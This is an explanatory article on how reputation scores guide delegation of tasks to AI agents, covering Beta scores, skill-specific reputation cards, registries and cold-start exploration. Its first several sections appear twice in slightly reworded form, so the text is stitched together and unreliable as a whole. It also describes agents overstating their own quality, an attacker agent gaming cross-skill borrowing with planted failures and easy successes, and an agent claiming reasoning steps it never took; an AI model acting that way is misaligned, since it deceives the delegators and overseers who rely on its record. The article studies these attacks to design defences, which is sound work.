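# How reputation metrics are used when tasks are delegated to AI agents, from choosing an agent to updating its record

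## What is an agent's reputation, and where does it enter a delegated task?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, which may include searching the web, running code, sending messages or spending money. People give tasks to agents, and agents give parts of their tasks to other agents. The party that hands over a task is the delegator and the party that takes it on is the delegatee; either can be a person or a machine. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on training agents to delegate, explains that a language model can hold only a limited amount of text in view at once, so it passes parts of a large job to separate instances and takes back condensed results.

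A delegator that has never worked with an agent must judge it mostly by its work for others. An agent's record is the stored history of its past tasks and their outcomes. Its reputation is what that record indicates about its reliability to those who can consult it. A reputation score is a number calculated from the record using a rule, and different rules give different scores for the same record.

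*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. A company transfers all three when it lets an outside agent read its files, spend from its budget and choose how to proceed, whereas a program that calls a spell-checker transfers none. Under the paper's scheme, a delegatee that subcontracts part of the work remains accountable for the whole. The paper also recommends doing short, predictable, unimportant tasks directly, because the overhead of negotiating, contracting and checking can exceed what they are worth.

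### One task, four stages

In an invented example, a manufacturer's purchasing assistant, an AI agent, needs a German supply contract translated into English by Friday. Two translation agents, A and B, offer to do it.

In matching, the assistant finds candidates and chooses one. It can use reputation as a filter, excluding agents below some score before it compares prices. In scoping, it decides what the chosen agent may do. It might let the agent read one contract or the whole folder of earlier ones, give it a small budget for a terminology service, and allow or forbid it to pass the annexes to somebody else. An agent with a better reputation gets wider limits. During monitoring, the assistant observes the work and inspects the result, and it can look less closely if the agent has a strong record. In updating, after the translation has passed or failed its check, the outcome is added to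 the agent's record and changes its score, which the next delegator then uses.

Tomašev and colleagues link reputation to matching, scoping, monitoring and updating, though not all in one place. They write that reputation matters throughout the life of a delegated task, but then describe only matching and scoping. They connect it to monitoring in a remark that higher trust lets a delegator spend less on oversight. They cover updating when they explain how a task closes, where a successful check releases the payment and changes the delegatee's reputation.

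The DeepMind paper reports no experiment, simulation or dataset, so its statement that reputation governs an agent's autonomy is a design proposal. The paper offers definitions, a classification of monitoring methods, a list of threats and some sample fields that developers could add to existing agent protocols. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) incorrectly cites it as a "comprehensive empirical study" of delegation patterns. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol for agents, accurately calls it a "conceptual treatment" that leaves implementation open.

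There is better evidence that agents make serious errors than that reputation records help delegators avoid unreliable agents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated document work in 52 professional domains. Even the most capable models of the day corrupted an average of 25% of the content over long workflows. The damage grew with the length of the document and of the workflow, and giving the models tools did not reduce it. Delegators therefore have good reason to want to know which agents are reliable, but it is less clear whether a record would show them, because the errors in these simulations were sparse, though severe. A hurried reader could easily miss one wrong liability clause in a forty-page translated contract, and the job would then enter the agent's record as a success.

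### Reputation and trust

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is private to each delegator and depends on the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still be the wrong choice for a particular task.

They describe trust first as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can do the task as intended, and in the next paragraph as a threshold that the delegator sets. It is clearer to keep the word "trust" for the belief and to treat the threshold as the minimum level of trust needed to delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) had already made this distinction in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They argue that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is yes or no and depends partly on how much risk the delegator is willing to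 accept.

A well-reputed agent can fall short in two ways, because the purchasing assistant's belief about the agent is separate from the threshold it sets for a task. Suppose a translation agent succeeds about nine times in ten. The assistant may accept that rate for a product description, since a colleague will notice a clumsy sentence and fix it, but require something nearer ninety-nine in a hundred for the supply contract. Here the threshold differs between the tasks while the belief stays the same. The belief can also differ from the reputation. If nearly all of the agent's past jobs were product descriptions, the assistant has reason to expect worse than the public figure of nine in ten on legal German.

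Reputation is also just one source of the belief. Castelfranchi and Falcone list others, including direct experience, observation, reasoning, stereotypes and what other people or agents communicate. A delegator that has used an agent every week for a year may find it the obvious choice, even if nobody else has heard of it.

### What a record can hold

An agent's record can be very small. In an experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model had to pass arithmetic questions such as 24 × 3 to one of two peers. It saw three numbers for each peer: how often it had used that peer, how many answers were correct, and the resulting success rate. Each peer answered correctly with a fixed probability, so the counts of right and wrong answers contained all the available evidence about it.

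There is much more to record about a contract translation. The fullest list in Tomašev and colleagues covers whether the agent completed the task, how much computing and time it used, whether it met its deadlines and kept to the constraints, and how good the delegator judged the result. An agent can do well on some of these and badly on others. A translator might deliver a fine text a day early after pasting the contract into an outside service that the assistant had told it not to use. Combining these results into a single score requires deciding how much the breach counts against the quality, and a delegator who reads only the score won't learn that there was a breach.

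The DeepMind paper describes three ways to implement reputation. The most direct is a tamper-proof ledger, such as a blockchain, with one entry for every completed task, so an agent cannot delete its failures. However, the ledger does not prevent unfair quality marks from being entered, and those become permanent too. An agent can also build a spotless ledger by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

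Their proposed answer is to replace a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific skills. Other parties issue these statements about what the agent can do, and anyone can check the cryptographic signatures. The purchasing assistant could search for agents that hold a credential in legal translation from a consortium it respects. This fits the distinction between reputation and trust fairly well, because the delegator sees evidence about the kind of work it needs. A signature proves who vouched for the agent, but the assistant still has to judge whether that party assessed the agent carefully. *AgentReputation* (2026), a later proposed architecture for agents that write, review and audit software, similarly uses "reputation cards" that depend on context, so an agent with a good reputation for writing patches does not automatically have one for security audits.

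The remaining approach scores how the agent worked. A transparency score would reflect how clear and sound its reasoning and explanations were, and a safety score would reflect whether it followed set protocols. Such scores could reveal that the translator leaked the contract even though its translation was good. I would put more weight on the safety score, if only because a delegator can often check compliance against logs of the agent's actions.

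## What is an agent's reputation, and where does it enter a delegated task?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It may search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. People give tasks to agents, which may pass parts of them to other agents. The delegator hands over a task and the delegatee takes it on; either can be a person or a machine. One reason language models delegate is that they can process only a limited amount of text at once, as *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on training agents to delegate, explains. On a large job, a model passes pieces to separate instances and gets back condensed results.

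A delegator that has never worked with an agent must judge it mostly by its work for others. An agent's record is the stored history of its tasks and their outcomes. Its reputation is what others can infer about its reliability by consulting its record. A reputation score is a number calculated from the record, and different rules for calculating it give different scores for the same history.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. A company that lets an outside agent read its files, spend from its budget and choose how to proceed transfers all three, while a program that calls a spell-checker transfers none. In the paper's scheme, an agent that subcontracts part of the work remains accountable for the whole.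 The paper also notes that for a short, predictable, unimportant task, negotiating, contracting and checking can take more effort than the task is worth, so the delegator is better off doing it directly.

### One task, four stages

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent needs a German supply contract translated into English by Friday, and two translation agents, A and B, offer to do it.

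The assistant first finds candidates and chooses one, a step called matching. It can use reputation as a filter, dropping agents below some score before it compares prices. The next step is scoping, in which the assistant decides what the chosen agent may do. It might let the agent read one contract or the whole folder of earlier ones, give it a small budget for a terminology service, and allow or forbid it to pass the annexes to somebody else. The assistant sets wider limits for an agent with a better reputation. During monitoring, it observes the work and inspects the result, and it can look less closely if the agent has a strong record. Updating follows once the translation has passed or failed its check. The outcome is added to the agent's record, the score changes, and the next delegator starts from the new score.

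Tomašev and colleagues link reputation to all four parts of a delegated task (matching, scoping, monitoring and updating), but not in one place. They write that reputation matters throughout the task, but then describe only its role in matching and scoping. Elsewhere, they link it to monitoring by noting that higher trust lets a delegator reduce oversight. They cover updating when they describe how a task closes, where verification is the basis for releasing payment and changing the delegatee's reputation.

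The DeepMind paper tests none of this and reports no experiment, simulation or dataset. It offers definitions, a classification of monitoring methods, a list of threats and some sample fields that developers could add to existing agent protocols. Its statement that reputation governs an agent's autonomy is a design proposal. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) wrongly cites the paper as a "comprehensive empirical study" of delegation patterns. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for an economic protocol for agents, correctly calls it a "conceptual treatment" that leaves implementation open.

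The evidence that agents make serious errors is stronger than the evidence that reputation records help delegators avoid them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated how users might hand work to language models in 52 professional domains. Even the most capable models at the time corrupted an average of 25% of document content over long workflows. The damage grew with document and workflow length, and giving the models tools did not reduce it. Delegators therefore have good reason to want to know which agents are reliable. It is less clear whether a record would show this, because the errors in these simulations were sparse, though severe. A hurried reader could easily miss one wrong liability clause in a forty-page translated contract, and the job would then enter the translator's record as a success.

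### Reputation and trust

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is private to one delegator and depends on the context, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still be the wrong choice for a particular task.

They use "trust" inconsistently, first for the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can do the task as intended, and in the next paragraph for a threshold that the delegator sets. It is clearer to use "trust" only for the belief and to treat the threshold as the minimum level the belief must reach. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) had already made this distinction in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They argue that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is yes or no and depends partly on how much risk the particular delegator is willing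 to accept.

A well-reputed agent can therefore fall short because the task requires a high success rate. Suppose a translation agent succeeds about nine times in ten. The purchasing assistant may accept that rate for a product description, since a colleague will notice and fix a clumsy sentence, but it may want something nearer ninety-nine in a hundred for the supply contract. The agent can also fall short because the assistant's own estimate is lower than the public figure. If nearly all of the agent's past jobs were product descriptions, the assistant has reason to expect a success rate below nine in ten on legal German.

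Reputation is also only one source of a delegator's belief about an agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone list it alongside direct experience, observation, reasoning and social stereotypes. An agent that nobody else has heard of may be the obvious choice for a delegator that has used it every week for a year.

### What a record can hold

An agent's record can be as small as three numbers. In an experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model had to pass arithmetic questions about as hard as 24 × 3 to one of two peers. For each peer, it saw how many questions the peer had already received, how many it had answered correctly, and the resulting success rate. Each peer had its own set probability of answering correctly, so there was little else about it worth recording.

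With a contract, there is much more to record. The fullest list in Tomašev and colleagues covers whether the agent completed the task, how much computing and time it used, whether it met its deadlines and kept to the constraints, and how good the delegator judged the result. An agent can do well on some of these and badly on others. A translator might deliver a fine text a day early after pasting the contract into an outside service that the assistant had told it not to use. Combining these measures into a single score means deciding how much the breach counts against the quality, and a delegator who reads only the score won't learn that there was a breach.

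The DeepMind paper describes three ways to implement reputation. The most direct is a tamper-proof ledger, such as a blockchain, with one entry for every completed task. The ledger prevents an agent from deleting its failures, but it also makes unfair quality marks permanent. An agent can still inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

To address this, they propose signed credentials for specific skills. Other parties issue statements about what the agent can do, each with a cryptographic signature that anyone can check, and the agent's reputation becomes a collection of these statements instead of one number. The purchasing assistant could search for agents that hold a credential in legal translation from a consortium it trusts. This suits a delegator whose trust depends on context, because it sees evidence about the kind of work it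 needs. A signature proves who vouched for the agent, but the assistant still has to judge whether that party checked carefully. *AgentReputation* (2026), a later design that is also a proposed architecture, takes a similar approach, using context-dependent "reputation cards" for agents that propose patches, review code and audit security.

The remaining approach scores how the agent worked. A transparency score would reflect how clear and sound its reasoning and explanations were, and a safety score would reflect whether it followed set protocols. Such measures could catch the translator that produced a good translation but leaked the contract. The safety score seems more reliable, because a delegator can often check compliance against logs of what the agent did. In their discussion of monitoring, Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal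 state, so an agent might earn a high transparency score by clearly describing steps it never took.

### Older roots

Most of these parts are decades old. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how processors in a network can share tasks by negotiation. A processor with a task, called the manager, announces the task with eligibility conditions and a deadline. Idle processors that qualify send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. The contractor does the work and reports back while the manager monitors it. A contractor may also split its task further and become a manager itself. In Smith's worked example, processors without sensors recruit sensor nodes to help map vehicle traffic.

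Smith's protocol includes matching, monitoring and some scoping, since the award names the sensors that the contractor must use, but it doesn't include reputation. A bid in the traffic example gives the node's position and sensors, which show what it can do now, but nothing about how its earlier contracts went. The closest thing to a record is in a footnote, where a manager uses past responses to its announcements to guess which nodes to address. Smith presumably needed nothing more, because his processors all worked on one shared problem and none had a motive to overstate what it could do.

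That assumption fails once agents serve different owners, and trust then becomes a separate question. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) classifies delegation by how far the delegator specifies the task, whether the delegatee may subdelegate, and who keeps control. The DeepMind paper cites this work when it calls delegation more than decomposition. *Principles of Trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998), on multi-agent systems, describes trust as a bet on another agent and proposes a "degree of trust" as the basis for deciding whether to delegate.

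### The Beta score, and two agents

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gave the field a simple way to turn a history of ratings into a number. Online markets such as eBay added ratings together, but Jøsang and Ismail wanted a rule based on statistics.

Their rule treats an agent as having some unknown probability of success. Before any task, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success then shifts the weight towards 1 and each failure towards 0, and the curve that describes the result is a beta distribution, hence the name. The score is the average of that curve:

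score = (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2)

In effect the rule starts every agent off with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and a perfect history never quite reaches 1. The usual variance formula for a beta distribution also gives a standard deviation, a measure of how far the true probability may plausibly lie from the score:

standard deviation = √( score × (1 − score) / (tasks + 3) )

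As an illustration, suppose translation agent A has completed 20 tasks, 18 of them successfully, so its score is 19/22. Translation agent B has completed only 3, all successfully, so its score is 4/5.

| Agent | Successes | Plain success rate | Beta score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.072 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.163 |

B has a higher plain success rate than A but a lower Beta score, because the Beta rule allows for the chance that a mediocre translator could do three good jobs by luck. One standard deviation either side of the score runs from about 0.79 to 0.94 for A and from about 0.64 to 0.96 for B, so B may well be the better translator, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell. An agent with 7 successes and 1 failure, the example Jøsang and Ismail use, also scores exactly 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.121. A delegator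 who sees only the scores cannot distinguish this agent from B.

Whether a task counts as a "success" also depends on who judges it. For Jøsang and Ismail, no objective reputation exists, only an agent's reputation as seen by whoever gave the feedback. This seems at odds with the public history in the DeepMind paper, but the two are compatible because people can read the same record and still disagree about which raters to believe. Two delegators can then compute different scores for agent A without either making a mistake.

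Castelfranchi and Falcone raised an older objection to basing the decision on a probability at all, in reply to the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk in commerce. They said that the probability follows from beliefs about the other party, and that doubts about its competence call for different precautions from doubts about its willingness. Agent A, for example, may have failed twice because it misunderstood a legal term, in which case the purchasing assistant could send a glossary with the contract. Or it may have skipped two annexes to save computing costs, and a glossary would not help. The score is 0.864 either way, so the assistant would have to look for the reason in the record, if anyone wrote it down.

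## How does reputation decide which agent gets the task?

A delegator can set a minimum reputation score for candidates, rank them by score, or weigh the score against price and speed. These methods can select different agents from the same two records.

### A minimum, a ranking or a trade-off

OpenFi, a product that checks AI agents before it runs them, lets developers set a minimum trust score. It rejects any agent below that score and lists the reasons. The party doing the work can also set a minimum for clients. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain and collecting feedback on them. Monad's *ERC-8004*, a guide for developers on the Monad blockchain, suggests that services could turn away clients with poor histories. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator write the minimum into the task specification, as a list of certifications an agent must hold to get the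 job.

How strict a minimum score is depends on the rule used to calculate the score. Under the Beta rule, an agent that has never failed needs 98 tasks to reach 0.99. A purchasing assistant that required 0.99 for its supply contract would exclude every agent with a shorter record, however good. With a minimum of 0.75, translation agents A (0.864) and B (0.800) both qualify.

To rank A and B, the assistant has to decide how to treat B's short record. The Beta score puts A first. A more cautious rule subtracts one standard deviation from each score, which leaves A at 0.79 and B at 0.64. This widens the gap from 0.06 to 0.16 and puts B below the minimum of 0.75. The cautious rule lowers an agent's score when evidence is missing, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Always choosing the top-ranked agent also concentrates both the work and the new evidence on that agent.

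*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining agents' feedback from different blockchains, penalizes short records more bluntly. It multiplies an agent's average rating by a factor that starts at 0.5 for a single rating, grows with the logarithm of the number of ratings and reaches 1 at 1,024. If a success counts as 100 and a failure as 0, A gets 4,511 points out of 7,000 and B gets 4,055, before bonuses and penalties. But an agent with 1,024 ratings that average 60 gets 4,200, which beats B even though B has never failed a task. Both Beta rules rank B above that agent.

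Ranking agents by reputation ignores price. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly reputable agents to charge more, so a delegator can pay more to reduce its risk. Their goal is Pareto optimality, which means the delegator should never choose an agent if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. This rule eliminates clearly worse offers, but it doesn't determine whether to choose a more expensive, safer agent or a cheaper, riskier one. To make that choice, the delegator has to put a monetary value on failure.

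Suppose A charges €60 and B charges €40, and a bad translation would cost the company L euros. If the assistant takes the Beta score as the chance of success, the expected costs are:

A: 60 + 0.136 × L

B: 40 + 0.200 × L

A and B are equal when L is about €314. B is the better choice for a product description, where a mistake takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, and A is better for a contract with a liability clause. With the cautious scores, the crossover falls to about €129. Neither calculation matters if A can't finish by Friday, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to check an agent's current workload and remaining budget as well as its reputation.

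How the delegator divides the job also affects the match. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a narrow task is easier to match reliably than a general request. They suggest that a delegator draft several ways of dividing a task, check each against the available agents, and get estimates of success, cost and duration before choosing one. The purchasing assistant might separate the contract's legal text from its technical annexes, and A might then be the best candidate for only one of the two parts.

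### Registries, bids and what agents claim about themselves

The assistant has to find agents before it can compare them. It can search a central registry that lists agents with their skills, past activity, completion rates and availability. Tomašev and colleagues think registries are unlikely to scale, though they have no measurements to support this. They prefer decentralised market hubs, where agents bid for tasks, as in Smith's Contract Net, and the delegator checks their skills through digital certificates. Agents built on language models can also discuss the task in ordinary language before either side commits.

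A registry operator can count completed tasks itself, but in an open market each bidder writes its own bid. The assistant therefore depends more on certificates and on records from elsewhere, which false feedback may have distorted.

A directory entry can be as unreliable as a bid. Under Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and other agents use the card to decide what to send it. Prakash (2026) objects in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* that A2A does not adequately separate the abilities an agent claims from those someone else has confirmed. The blockchain directories have a similar gap. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* requires a registration file with a natural-language description, which may cover what the agent does, how it works and what it charges, and the agent's owner can update the file. If an entry reads "legal translation,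 German to English", the assistant cannot tell from the entry alone whether the agent can do that work.

Prakash simulated a delegator that believes agents' claims about their own quality. Ten agents had true quality levels between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. Over 100 tasks, choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, choosing at random gave 0.68, and choosing by attested quality gave 0.95. Following the claims did worse than choosing at random because it picked an exaggerating agent every time, while a random choice usually picks an honest one.

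That last figure is an upper limit, because Prakash gave the "attested" delegator the true values, and real attestations can be wrong or out of date. The worse-than-random result also depends on the set-up. Prakash varied the share of exaggerating agents, the size of the exaggeration and the number of agents. Choosing by self-claimed quality did worse than random choice in 10 of the 36 combinations, mainly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. When few agents exaggerated, or did so only slightly, following the claims could beat random choice.

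A small test with real models adds little evidence. It used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest quality. Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks on a scale of 1 to 10. Choosing agents by their claimed quality averaged 8.90 and choosing at random averaged 9.30, but always choosing Sonnet, supposedly the best of the three, also averaged 9.30. Sonnet graded its own answers as well as the others', and ten tasks are too few to conclude much from a difference of 0.4.

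Prakash proposes labeling every quality claim with its source: the agent itself, the software that measured its recent work, a third party that vouches for it, or an outside benchmark. Each claim would apply to one skill. A delegator could then give a benchmark result of 0.85 in reasoning more weight than an agent's own claim of 0.95. The proposal has no working system for issuing or signing the third-party claims. Of the four labels, the one for measured recent work is closest to a reputation that other delegators would build up task by task.

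### Why one overall score misleads

A score from real work can still mislead if it combines measurements of different things. Under ERC-8004, a client leaves feedback as a number and can add tags to show what the number measures, such as quality or uptime. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains that the tags are optional so that different communities can develop their own categories. Anyone who calculates a score therefore has to decide how to treat numbers with missing or unfamiliar tags.

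QuickNode's *OAO ENS Identity Scanner* page, an agent's entry in a public ERC-8004 explorer, gives the agent an overall reputation of 66, with low confidence. The formula combines a feedback score of 62, weighted at 59%, with a reliability score of 100 and a score of 50 for the risk that one party is posing as many. The feedback score comes from a single rating, because the formula excluded the same client's other rating, which was tagged "hola". A delegator that looked only at the 66 wouldn't know that the feedback came from one client or that the feedback score was lower than the overall score.

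*AgentReputation* describes a scenario in which choosing by overall score leads to the wrong agent. The task is a security audit of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, for a financial service that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. It might also have done ten security tasks, but only automated scanners checked them. Agent β is newer and has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and human experts checked the audits.

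β's success rate over both kinds of work is about 87%. The scenario gives no success rate for α's security tasks, but even if α had failed all ten, its overall rate would be 90%. An overall success rate therefore favours α. Subtracting a standard deviation favours it more, because α has done many more tasks. The correction that protected the purchasing assistant from a short record makes the choice worse here, since nearly all of α's long record is about a different kind of work.

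The system proposed in *AgentReputation* creates an entry for each task that records the agent, the task, the kind of check, the strength of the check, the outcome and the time, with a field for later disputes or penalties. It sorts these entries into reputation cards, one for each kind of work, and gives more weight to recent entries and stronger checks. It ranks checks by how much they reveal and how hard they are to manipulate. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, ranks lowest. Automated tests rank above it, and review by an expert who looks for ways to break the result ranks above both.

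A component called the policy engine uses the cards to decide which agent gets a task. For the audit, it ignores α's debugging card and compares the two agents' security cards. α's card lists ten weakly checked tasks and β's lists thirty strongly checked ones, so the engine ranks β higher. The engine can reject α or require a larger deposit from it to take the job. α can still do less important security work under expert review and gradually earn a better card.

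*AgentReputation* reports no experiment, and its ranking puts an expert's review above a scanner's result without fixing how many scanner results equal one review. That number can change which agent wins in the paper's own scenario. Suppose α passed all ten of its scanner checks. The Beta rule then gives α's security card a score of 0.92, against 0.83 for β's, so α still wins unless each scanner result counts for less than about 0.38 of an expert review. The paper lists how to measure the strength of a check as an open problem. A delegator could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum amount of expert-checked experience, which would exclude α, but this works only if enough candidates have that experience.

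The checks are also hard to describe. Two marketplaces could both record an "expert review" when one reviewer spent an hour on the code and the other spent a week. *AgentReputation* notes that there is no standard vocabulary for stating what a check covered, what evidence it required and what counted as a pass. Experts disagree and automated tools raise false alarms, so the system would also need to track how reliable the checkers are.

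The cryptocurrency exchange OKX emphasises a single record for each agent in the marketplace it launched in beta on 30 June 2026. In its announcement, quoted in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), OKX said that "reputation accumulates in one place regardless of how the work was completed". Each agent keeps one identity for everything from instant micropayments to complex projects paid through escrow, in which the money stays locked until the work is accepted. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reports that the platform combines two ways of finding an agent, a directory of agents and a board of jobs for which agents bid.

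According to Castro, early demand was for small, cheap, repeatable services such as market data and pre-transaction risk checks. If one total covered all of these, thousands of price queries could outweigh a few negotiated contracts. However, a single record does not have to be reduced to a single score. OKX's statement is about payment methods and task complexity, and a delegator could still sort the record by skill if every entry named the type of work. OKX also describes separate evaluator agents voting on disputed jobs, and the results would be more informative than a count of completed jobs if delegators could see them.

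### A score for each skill

Separate cards contain less evidence than a combined record. Suppose A's 20 translations were 16 product descriptions, 15 of them successful, and 4 contracts, 3 of them successful. For the supply contract, the assistant now has four relevant results instead of twenty. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, fill the gap with results from related skills, at a discount:

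score for skill k = Σ [ w(k, j) × n(j) × s(j) ] / Σ [ w(k, j) × n(j) ]

Both sums run over every skill j in the agent's record. The number of tasks the agent has done in skill j is n(j), and its average result on them, between 0 and 1, is s(j). The weight w(k, j) determines how much a result in skill j counts towards skill k, and w(k, k) is always 1. If all the other weights are 0, the formula scores each skill only on its own results, and if they are all 1, it gives a single overall score. Xia and Wang settled on 0.1 for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones.

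With these weights, A's contract score is (4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 16 × 0.9375) / (4 + 0.1 × 16), or 0.80, which is between its success rates on contracts (0.75) and overall (0.90). The example shows only the arithmetic, because Xia and Wang limit their method to tasks whose outcome a program can check and list translation among the services it doesn't cover.

They ran simulations with 12 agents and 4 skills to find out when borrowing is worthwhile. Their measure was routing regret, the amount by which the chosen agent's true ability falls short of the best available agent's, averaged over the skills. Borrowing won under three conditions together:

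- The agents differed in what they were good at. If they didn't, an overall score was good enough.
- The delegator had few results for each skill. With plenty, each skill's own results were good enough.
- Results in the skills were correlated. If they weren't, the borrowed results were irrelevant.

When agents differed strongly and had one result per skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing across skills and 0.176 when each skill was judged only on its own results. When skills were uncorrelated, borrowing with fixed weights did slightly worse than the alternatives. Xia and Wang avoided this loss by multiplying the borrowing weight by the measured correlation between two skills, and borrowing nothing where the correlation was negative.

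To see whether real agents specialise enough for this to matter, they analysed published logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in apps for things such as phone contacts, payments and music. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks. Each agent paired one of four ways of organising its work with one of four language models, all now old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 70B.

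| How the delegator chooses | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, the best overall, for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each single task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Phone, payment and music tasks each had a different best agent. Choosing the agent by app raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Choosing by task gives an upper bound on the success rate, since a delegator would have to know the results beforehand.

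The five points probably overstate the benefit. Xia and Wang picked each app's best agent and measured the gain on the same results, so choosing by app could not lower the score, and an agent's lucky run on one app counts as specialisation. Luck matters more in small samples, and the gains were larger there. In three subsets with about 9 to 12 tasks per agent and app, the average score rose by 0.06 to 0.09. It rose by 0.04 with 24 tasks, and by only 0.01 on a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to the correlation between skills, which was also highest in the harder set. Choosing agents on half of the logs and measuring the gain on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

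The comparison also doesn't test the borrowing formula, because its delegator used each app's results separately. Xia and Wang expect larger gains in future marketplaces, where agents may be more specialised and have more uneven records, but this is still only a prediction from the simulation.

### Reputation in a skill the agent has never tried

Borrowing has a serious weakness because the discount can cancel out. If B's three successes were all product descriptions, its score for contracts is (0.1 × 3 × 1) / (0.1 × 3) = 1.00, since the 0.1 discount appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

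| Weight on product descriptions | A's contract score | B's contract score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With any borrowing at all, the assistant would give the contract to the agent that has never translated one.

Xia and Wang used the AppWorld data to test an attack based on this. They added an agent with a perfect record in note-taking, no record in phone tasks and no ability to do them. Among the honest agents, results in the two skills had a correlation of 0.86, so it looked reasonable to use an agent's record in one to estimate its ability in the other. Before the attack, the router (the program that assigns tasks) sent phone tasks to the best phone agent, and its regret was 0. Afterwards it sent them to the attacker, and its regret rose to 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

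The number of tasks cancels out, as the discount does, so a single note-taking success is enough, and limiting how many easy tasks an agent can accumulate doesn't help. Capping the borrowed amount also failed. Estimating the weights from the data failed too, because the skills really were correlated. A detector identified the attackers perfectly by their flawless record in one skill and lack of any record in the other, but flagging them had no effect until the router acted on the flag. Xia and Wang point out that Prakash's attestations would not have stopped the attack either, because the note-taking record is genuine.

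The defence that worked was a zero-evidence gate, which stops the router from giving an agent credit for related work if the agent has no results of its own in the skill. The gate brought regret back to 0 and preserved the benefit of choosing by skill among the honest agents. It also disadvantages honest newcomers. For example, a good translator of product descriptions seeking its first contract loses the credit for related work when it has nothing else to offer.

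The gate also opens after an agent's first result, even if that result is a failure. An attacker can fail one phone task on purpose and then outweigh it with easy successes. Xia and Wang found that 64 perfect note-taking tasks were enough to win the phone tasks again after one planted failure. After two or more planted failures, 64 were not enough, and Xia and Wang did not test higher numbers. Where the honest agents are strong, the attacker has a higher score to beat, so the bypass takes more work.

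Part of the problem is that the formula makes no allowance for a short record, so one success in one task gives a score of 1.00. Adding the Beta rule's imaginary success and failure would give A 0.72 for contracts and B 0.57. B would then need 17 flawless product descriptions to overtake A, instead of one. Xia and Wang did not test this defence, and an owner determined to win the contract could still have its agent translate 17 product descriptions first.

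## What happens when an agent is new, renamed or rebuilt?

An agent without a record struggles to get the work it needs to build one. Under the Beta rule, a newcomer starts at 0.5, so a purchasing assistant that requires 0.75 will never give it a first translation job. *AgentReputation* lists this "cold start" among its open problems, because protecting delegators from unreliable newcomers also keeps out good ones. The same problem arises when an old agent returns under a new name, or keeps its name but gets a new model.

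### Paying to find out

A delegator can help newcomers by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's score. This exploratory rule adds one standard deviation, where the cautious rule subtracted it. Agent A then gets 0.864 + 0.072, or 0.94, and agent B gets 0.800 + 0.163, or 0.96, so the assistant picks B. The bonus shrinks as B's record grows, so B keeps getting work only if it does well. An agent with no record gets only 0.79 and would need two successes elsewhere to overtake A.

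Exploring can be expensive. Suppose a bad translation of the supply contract would cost the company €2,000. At the earlier prices of €60 for A and €40 for B, the expected cost is €333 with A and €440 with B. Suppose also that the assistant keeps sending contracts to B until B fails one or completes three.

| Trial contract | Chance that B gets this far | Expected cost with B | Difference from A |
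|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | €440 | +€107 |
| 2 | 80% | €373 | +€41 |
| 3 | 67% | €326 | −€7 |

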